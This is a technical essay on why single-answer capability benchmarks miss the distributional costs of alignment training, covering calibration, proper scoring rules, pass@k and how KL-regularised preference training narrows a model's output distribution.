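# Why standard capability benchmarks miss the distributional costs of alignment training

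## Alignment training and the claim that large models pay no tax

Alignment training turns a language model that predicts text into an assistant. Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text until it predicts well what comes next. The result, a base model, has a great deal of knowledge and skill but no particular tendency to answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers then train it further to be helpful, honest and safe, mainly by giving it good answers to imitate and rewarding the kinds of answer people prefer. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are aligned models in this sense (papers often call them "instruct" or "instruction-tuned" models).

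The alignment tax is the capability a model loses during alignment training. The standard reference on its size is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models of seven sizes. They found that the small models lost accuracy on common tests, while the largest lost almost nothing and often gained. These tests were single-answer benchmarks, which take one answer per question and report the share that is correct. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training can shift those probabilities a good deal without changing the top answer. Capability lost in this way is a distributional cost, and accuracy results don't show whether large models avoid it.

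### How a base model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a stop marker. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

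$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

These probabilities, over all the answers the model could produce, make up its output distribution for that prompt. Two runs on the same prompt usually give different answers. How different depends partly on the temperature, $T$. The program divides the model's raw token scores $z_i$ by $T$ before converting them to probabilities, so $p_i \propto e^{z_i/T}$. At $T=1$ the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Lower values shift probability towards the tokens that were already most likely, and at $T=0$ the program always takes the top token.

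A base model continues the text it is given, which often does not produce an answer. The textbook chapter *Post-training* (2025) gives an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, in which the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences" produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", presumably because lists of similar exercises are common on the web. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model, named Bush, added his dates in office and stopped. Both models produced the right name, but only the aligned model treated the prompt as a question. This matters for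 interpreting benchmark scores because a model can gain accuracy just by getting better at recognising when it should answer a question.

### What each kind of training does

Most later work uses variations of a training recipe from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the recipe to the base model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

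Alignment training began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and training raised the probability of each token in those responses. As in pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token, but from a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text (about 13,000 prompts).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) followed. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number $r$. For each pair in which a labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training minimises

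$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference between two rewards is then an estimate of the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other. A difference of 0 means an even chance and a difference of 2 means about 88%. Finally an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the fine-tuned model to earn high rewards, by maximising the average of

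$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

over responses sampled from the model. Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started as. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes DPO's loss function as based on the Bradley–Terry model, the formula above that links reward differences to preferences. DPO trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

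Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and subtle human preferences, and RLVR as a way to boost performance in domains where a program can check the answer. So RLVR mostly trains reasoning skill, not helpfulness, honesty or safety. Because RLVR and RLHF share optimisation methods, evidence about how RLVR changes a model's output distribution is informative about alignment training, but only by analogy.

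### The tax in 2021 and early 2022

An early set of measurements involved hardly any training at all. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, took up the general worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, and tested it with a long prompt: 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They placed it in front of every request. They also tried context distillation, which trains the prompt's effect into the model so that nobody has to supply it. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the new one, the loss is

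$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

In words, the new model without the prompt should give the same probabilities as the old model with it. (The target here is a whole distribution. RLHF has no such target, only a score to raise.)

On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt made the smaller models noticeably worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters somewhat better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Askell and colleagues found a small tax that did not depend significantly on model size, though formatting details changed the score much more than the prompt did. They concluded that this kind of intervention imposes little tax on large models, but added that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance.

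RLHF is a more intensive intervention. Ouyang and colleagues found that after RLHF their models did worse than GPT-3 on the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a scene) and on French-to-English translation. They called this an alignment tax and said it matters because people have an incentive to use unaligned models if aligned ones are less capable.

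To reduce these performance losses, they continued some of the original training during RLHF by mixing in updates that raised the probability of pretraining text. This adds a term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(x)]$ over that text to the objective. The change reduced the losses on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and labelers did not like the outputs any less. The model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, on a later version of SQuAD and on translation. Raising $\beta$, the more obvious way to keep a model close to where it started, worked worse. It cut the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on DROP or SQuAD.

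The models' gains were large by comparison. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that it had made these gains without reducing GPT-3's abilities, "as measured by our model's performance on academic NLP evaluations". That qualifier is accurate, and the claim rests entirely on those evaluations.

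### The "almost-categorical no"

Bai and colleagues studied the question more systematically, using seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models, and chose the better of two responses at each turn. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two. Most of the experiments used a static dataset of about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

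Bai and colleagues used a simpler training process than OpenAI's. They started from context-distilled models, skipped supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, and did not mix in pretraining text. Their KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001, so small that they thought it might be unnecessary. If large models kept their accuracy after this training, a special protective measure could not explain the result.

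They then averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks for each model size, before and after RLHF:

| Benchmark | Task | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many academic subjects | The right option of four |
| ARC-Easy | School science questions | The right option |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | The right option |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science questions | The right option of four |
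| HellaSwag | Continuing a described scene | The right continuation of four |
| Lambada | Completing a passage | The missing last word |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | Any accepted form of the answer |

RLHF lowered the small models' average scores, and Bai and colleagues call the taxes there "severe". At 13 and 52 billion parameters, the RLHF models beat their base models on everything except TriviaQA when tested zero-shot, with the question alone. Bai and colleagues called this gain an "alignment bonus". When the models were tested few-shot, with some solved examples placed before the question, the averages were about the same. Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models, and answered with "an almost-categorical no".

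The size pattern is less clear than it is usually made to sound. Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters, but they tested no model between 2.7 and 13 billion, so it could lie anywhere in that gap. They also point out that the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. Small models were learning from judgments about text quite unlike their own, which may explain some of their losses. The multiple-choice format, which lists the options in the prompt, also tends to help large models and hurt small ones, so scores improve with size more abruptly than they otherwise would.

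The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results suggests that the bonus is more like easier access to existing ability than new ability. Solved examples show a base model what kind of text should come next, and once it has them the aligned model's lead disappears. OpenAI had similarly said that its own training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. The bonus is still useful, since most people who use an assistant do not supply solved examples. But it could offset a real loss elsewhere in the same zero-shot average. The few-shot comparison is therefore the cleaner test of whether anything was lost, and there the large aligned models performed about as well as their base models.

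The case for "no tax" also includes evidence beyond the seven benchmarks. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final RLHF models to the context-distilled ones. They also preferred the RLHF models' responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advise caution because many of the writers' prompts were easy. Training a reward model on summarisation together with helpfulness and harmlessness did not reduce its accuracy on either.

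The coding result is probably the most impressive. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python and gave them the ordinary conversational RLHF, with almost no code in the feedback. On HumanEval, where a model writes the body of a function and a program tests it, RLHF lowered the small models' scores and raised the large models' scores. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, for $k$ up to 100. The RLHF model beat its base model at every $k$.

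This coding test is the paper's only capability test that takes many answers per question, and its result favours the aligned model, but it covers a single benchmark and a single model size. Bai and colleagues were worried that RLHF had narrowed the model's outputs, so they tried ten combinations of sampling settings (temperature and a related cut-off on unlikely tokens) for each model and each $k$ and kept the best, which lets a higher temperature make up for some of the narrowing. The base model also did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of coding examples. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that alignment training shrinks the set of problems a model can solve.

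The conclusion has lasted. OpenAI later reported nearly equal exam scores for GPT-4 before and after RLHF. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026) still cited the two Anthropic studies for the claim that the tax shrinks with scale within the model families studied, though it listed the Lambada result as an exception.

Yet the same models changed in other ways. Bai and colleagues write that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning typically have "much narrower, lower-entropy output distributions", meaning that probability is less widely spread over the possible outputs. In a test of gender bias, their RLHF models behaved much like context-distilled models sampled at a temperature of about 0.6. This effect appeared to grow with model size, which the team attributed to having trained the larger models for longer. On answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, the RLHF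 models were better than the base models at telling popular answers from unpopular ones, but worse at predicting the text of either. The team also feared that the narrowing would limit the variety of the new conversations they were collecting, and ran several versions of the model at once partly for that reason.

None of this enters the average behind the "almost-categorical no". Each of the seven benchmarks scores one answer per question as right or wrong. The large models' averages held steady or rose, and there is no good reason to doubt them. But RLHF could have halved the variety of the 52-billion-parameter model's answers, or broken the match between its confidence and its accuracy, without lowering any of the seven scores.

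## What an accuracy score leaves out

An accuracy score uses very little of the output distribution, and how little depends on the way the evaluator obtains the answer.

On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator usually compares the probabilities the model gives to the options and takes the highest. Write $p(j \mid x_i)$ for the probability of option $j$ on question $x_i$, and $y_i$ for the right option. Over $N$ questions the score is

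$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j\, p(j \mid x_i) = y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Only the identity of the top option enters the formula. On a four-option question the top option could have a probability of 0.26 or 0.999 and the score would be the same. So any change to the model that keeps the same option on top of every question leaves accuracy exactly where it was. The same goes for greedy decoding, which means generating text at temperature 0, provided the model keeps the same top token at each step of its answer.

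Changing the temperature, for example, never changes the order of a model's raw scores, because it divides them all by the same positive $T$. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. At $T=0.25$ these become roughly 0.72, 0.23, 0.05 and 0.003, and at $T=0.1$ the top option has 0.95. An uncertain answer now looks nearly certain, but the model's accuracy is the same. In temperature scaling, engineers fit a single value of $T$ on held-out data to make a model's confidence more realistic, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not change classification accuracy.

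A model's accuracy can even improve while its probabilities get worse. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer image classifier to sort small pictures into 100 categories. Late in training, its probabilities on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They attribute this to the fact that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. This classifier had no alignment training, so the result shows only that accuracy and probabilities can move in opposite directions in a real network.

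Some benchmarks instead draw one answer at random from the model. The expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad c_i = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} p(y \mid x_i)$$

This score uses the model's probabilities, but only through one average. A model with a moderate chance of answering each question correctly can therefore score the same as one that is certain to get some right and has almost no chance on the rest. The score also doesn't depend on how a model divides its probability among several correct answers.

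### Scores that use the probabilities

Log loss is the average of $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. All the figures below use natural logarithms, so a right answer given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Pretraining also minimises log loss, token by token.

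The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is a mean squared error. If $\hat p_i$ is the model's confidence in the answer it gave, and $a_i$ is 1 when that answer was right and 0 when it was wrong, then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - a_i)^2$$

A fuller version of the Brier score sums the squared errors over all the options. Both versions cap the penalty for a single mistake, so the Brier score is much less sensitive than log loss to rare, extremely confident errors.

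Expected calibration error (ECE) addresses calibration alone. Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, for instance, 80 should be right. Real data contain too few predictions at any exact confidence to check this directly, so the evaluator sorts them into $M$ bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

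$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and bins with more predictions carry more weight.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)$$

Entropy $H$ is zero when one answer has all the probability and $\log m$ when $m$ answers share it equally, so $e^{H}$ is the effective number of answers. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right, so low entropy is not a fault in itself. The ideal model has zero entropy on a question with one correct answer.

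### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians worked out long before language models which scores encourage a forecaster to report honest probabilities. The standard account is by Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome follows distribution $Q$ but announces distribution $P$, and let $S(P,Q)$ be the reward she then expects. The scoring rule is proper if

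$$S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

so that she can never gain by announcing something she does not believe. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$, so that any departure from her real beliefs costs her something.

Log loss is strictly proper, and it is easy to see why. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[-\log P(y)] = H(Q) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

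The entropy $H(Q)$ is the uncertainty in the outcome, which no forecaster can avoid. The second part, the KL divergence between what the forecaster believes and what she announces, is zero only if they match. The full Brier score is also strictly proper, and its extra penalty is the sum of squared differences, $\sum_j (p_j - q_j)^2$.

Accuracy corresponds to what Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score, which pays out if the forecast's most likely outcome happens. It is proper but not strictly proper. If $j^*$ is the top outcome in the announced forecast, the expected cost of announcing $P$ when the truth is $Q$ is

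$$\max_j q_j - q_{j^*}$$

This is zero whenever the announced top outcome is also the most likely one. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 55% chance can announce 99% without lowering their expected accuracy. This is another form of the invariance described at the start of this section, and it explains why false confidence raises log loss but doesn't change accuracy.

Scoring one random sample is worse because that score is not even proper. The expected reward is $\sum_j q_j p_j$, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss as the linear score, and a model maximises it by putting all the probability on the most likely outcome. Suppose the evidence supports one option with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. A model that reports exactly those probabilities and answers by sampling from them is right $0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 52\%$ of the time, while one that always gives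 the top option is right 70% of the time. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that, with two outcomes, the standard way of repairing this rule turns it into the zero-one score, which they say still has serious limitations as a measure of performance.

When a benchmark samples answers at temperature 1, narrowing the model's output distribution can raise accuracy even if the model learns nothing new. Part of a reported "alignment bonus" could therefore come from this narrowing rather than from improved capability.

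### The same answers with different confidence

Suppose two models give identical answers to a set of four-option questions and get 70% right. One always assigns probability 0.70 to its answer, and the other always assigns 0.99. Both spread the remaining probability evenly over the other three options.

| Measure | Confidence 0.70 | Confidence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top option | 0.70 | 0.70 |
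| Expected accuracy of one random sample | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Log loss | 0.94 | 1.72 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.07 |

The ECE figures are the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The first model's log loss is $-\log 0.70 = 0.36$ on the 70% of questions it gets right and $-\log 0.10 = 2.30$ on the rest, an average of 0.94. The second model's loss is almost zero when it is right. When it is wrong, it gives the correct option a probability of only 1 in 300, for a loss of 5.70, which brings its average to 1.72.

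A model that gave every option a probability of 0.25 would have a log loss of 1.39. The overconfident model has a higher loss than that, despite its 70% accuracy, so anyone betting with its probabilities would do better to treat the options as equally likely. The sampled-accuracy row puts the two models in the wrong order for anyone who needs the probabilities.

Real models show a similar pattern. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared base and aligned versions of several open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell only slightly, from 43.6% to 43.1%, while ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.45.

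A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't help a user tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The first model in the table is an example, because its confidence is 0.70 on every question. Suppose a third model has confidence 0.95 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half, and is right 95% and 45% of the time respectively. Its accuracy is also 70% and its ECE is also zero, but a user would know which answers to check. Log loss and the Brier score do reflect this difference. The third model's log loss is 0.77, compared with 0.94 for the first, and its Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.21. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) similarly points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

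ECE also depends on the number of bins and where they begin and end, as *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) points out. The same paper notes that the alternatives, log loss and the Brier score, mix calibration error with classification error. If a model became more accurate but less calibrated, its log loss could rise or fall. None of these numbers is enough alone, so it makes sense to report accuracy, ECE and one strictly proper score together.

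Developers rarely report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gives calibration. Difficulty is a poor excuse for the omission, at least for tests with checkable answers, because measuring calibration requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgment for each question. Accuracy scoring already produces the judgments. Getting the confidence takes a little more care, because a model's token probabilities can differ from the confidence it states in words, and an evaluator has to say which one the score describes.

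### Scoring "I don't know"

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary benchmarks discourage this, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade every answer as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score below a passable answer that contains a fabrication.

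*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, compares two of OpenAI's own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-mini has slightly lower accuracy than o4-mini, but it often abstains and makes far fewer errors, whereas o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. The team also tried a simple remedy on four frontier models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy for every model.

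Accuracy can therefore miss a real loss of calibration. It can also show an alignment "tax" when training has taught a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, which most people would count as an improvement.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

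$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ a mistake costs 1 point, at $t = 0.75$ it costs 3, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs 9. Ordinary accuracy is the special case $t = 0$, where mistakes are free.

There is a neat connection here with proper scoring rules. An equivalent way to set the incentive, which the *Nature* paper uses in its experiments, is to give 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence exceeds $t$, and average its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A little calculus gives

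$$\text{average score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{accuracy} - \text{Brier})$$

So a benchmark that varied its threshold over the whole range would measure accuracy and the Brier score together. Gneiting and Raftery describe the general theorem behind this, which Mark Schervish proved. Under some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted combination of such threshold decisions. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 and therefore penalizes extreme overconfidence much more heavily.

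### Repeated attempts

So far the examples have involved one answer per question. In many uses people can ask for several and keep whichever works, most obviously in programming, where tests show whether the code runs correctly. Pass@k measures success in that setting. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, and

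$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1 - (1-p_i)^k\big]$$

At $k=1$ this is the average of the $p_i$, the same as the accuracy of one random sample. At larger $k$ the spread of the $p_i$ also matters. For example, suppose one model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.5, while another always solves five of them and never solves the other five. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The first model reaches 0.75 with two attempts and $1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 0.999$ with ten, while the second stays at 0.5 however many times it tries.

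For a given average success rate $\bar p$, pass@k can range from $\bar p$, when the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest, to $1-(1-\bar p)^k$, when it is equally likely to solve every problem. A pass@1 of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a pass@10 anywhere from 0.5 to about 0.999.

The gap between single-sample and many-sample scores often comes from problems the model rarely solves. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's coding model Codex and the HumanEval test, shows three sample problems that the 12-billion-parameter model solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. At least one of 100 attempts would solve the third problem 39% of the time. If further training reduced that 0.005 to zero, the expected score on the problem would fall by 39 percentage points with 100 attempts, but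 by only half a point with one, which no benchmark could distinguish from noise.

Measuring pass@k takes care because the $p_i$ are unknown. Drawing $k$ answers per problem and checking whether any is right gives results that vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues show that estimating $p_i$ by the fraction of correct samples, $\hat p_i$, and putting it into the formula gives a biased result. For example, suppose the true probability is 0.5 and $k=2$, so the true pass@k is 0.75, and we draw two samples. The formula gives 0 if neither is correct (probability 1/4), 0.75 if one is correct (probability 1/2), and 1 if both are correct (probability 1/4). The average is 0.625, which is too low.

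Chen and colleagues draw more samples than they need, $n \ge k$, count the number $c$ that are correct, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. In the small case above, the estimator gives 0, 1 and 1 for the three outcomes, so its expected value is exactly 0.75. Chen and colleagues used $n=200$ for $k$ up to 100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula assumes the samples are independent draws from the model for the same prompt, and that $n$ is reasonably large compared with $k$, because the estimate is otherwise unstable.

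The Codex results also show that the best distribution depends on how many attempts the model gets. For a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Narrowing the distribution with a lower temperature helped when the model had one attempt but hurt when it had a hundred, because extra attempts add little if the programs are nearly identical.

The value of the extra coverage depends on whether something can pick out the correct answer. Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample and 77.5% with 100 samples and unit tests to identify a correct one. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the sample with the highest average token probability, it solved 44.5%. So most of the gain from repeated attempts required an outside check. A loss in pass@100 may not matter to someone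 who asks a chatbot one question and reads one reply.

### Questions with many valid answers

Coverage can also mean how many different answers a model gives when every attempt succeeds. Suppose one model responds to the prompt "Name one of the 20 standard amino acids" by choosing uniformly among the 20, while another always replies "glycine". Both models score 100% on a test that marks each reply as valid or invalid, and on pass@k for every $k$.

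Over ten draws the first model gives about eight different answers, since the expected number is

$$20\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{10}\right] \approx 8.0$$

The second model gives one. The two models' entropies are $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ and 0, which correspond to an effective 20 answers and 1 answer. A model can lose most of its variety without collapsing completely. If it says "glycine" 90% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other 19 amino acids, ten draws produce only about two different answers on average.

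Less varied outputs don't hurt a user who asks a single question. They do hurt someone who wants ten ideas for a story, a developer who uses a model to generate varied training data, and a researcher who needs simulated survey answers to vary as people's answers do. The researcher also needs the right proportions, so even a uniform distribution would usually be wrong. If 60% of a population would give one answer and 40% another, a good simulation reproduces that split, and the researcher can check whether it does with a strictly proper score such as log loss.

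### When narrowing does change accuracy

Changing a model's probabilities leaves its accuracy score the same only while its top answer stays the same, and training can change that answer. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.40, a small shift can swap their order. When training narrows the distribution onto the wrong answer, accuracy falls, and any single-answer benchmark will show the drop.

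Average accuracy can hide a complete loss of variety in a model's answers. Suppose the earlier model, which solves each of ten problems with probability 0.5, is trained until it gives one fixed answer to each. If seven of those answers are right, its accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7, which a report would call an improvement, but its pass@10 falls from 0.999 to 0.7. If only three are right, accuracy falls to 0.3 and the drop looks like a familiar alignment tax, though the loss of variety is the same.

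None of this is evidence that alignment training causes such losses. If a score can't detect a change, we would expect the steady averages in Bai and colleagues' large models whether or not the change occurred. Some narrowing is plainly good, such as losing a base model's tendency to follow a question with more questions. To show a loss, a researcher has to compare the base and aligned models on a measure that can detect it, and the aligned model may well do better, as it did in the Anthropic team's HumanEval test.

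## Why preference training narrows the range of answers

RLHF rewards a model for answers people prefer and penalises it for moving away from its starting probabilities. This optimisation problem has an exact solution, which gives how a fully trained model's probabilities should differ from its starting ones. Often the solution keeps the same top answer and puts much less probability on everything else.

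### The distribution that training aims for

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective from the first section can be written as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the price of moving. The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, though some analyses use the base model. Collecting terms gives

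$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1 and does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Each probability in the best possible model is therefore the starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the same formula, so the argument applies there too.

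GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers under this solution. The constant $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

At the optimum, the ratio of two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$, the value Bai and colleagues used, the better one ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 means that raters prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time, so a slight preference among raters becomes a near certainty in the optimal model.

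### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have a "typicality bias", a preference for text that is familiar and predictable. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. A base model's log-probability is a convenient measure of how typical a text is, so they write the reward as

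$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels.) Putting this reward into the solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training simply raises their starting probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so that the power is 5, and the model starts with four equally good answers:

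| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.28 |
| At the optimum | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.60 |

The effective number of answers falls from 3.6 to 1.8. The chance that ten attempts produce answer D at least once falls from 65% to less than 1%. Answer A is still the most likely, so a benchmark that scores only the most likely answer gives the same result before and after training. Sampling at a temperature of 0.2 has the same effect on these four answers.

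The top answer can change when the answers are not equally good. A less familiar answer overtakes a more familiar one if its true reward is higher by more than $(\alpha+\beta)\log(p_1/p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the starting probabilities of the more and less familiar answers. In the example, the gap must exceed 0.14 for B to overtake A, whereas 0.03 would be enough without the bias. Typicality bias can therefore also reduce accuracy by keeping a familiar answer ahead of a slightly better one.

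In tests that generate text, sharpening can change the greedy output even though the formula preserves the most probable *whole* answer, because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. Before sharpening, greedy decoding starts with the second word, which has a total probability of 0.6. After sharpening to the power 5, the first word has probability 0.68, so greedy decoding starts with it instead.

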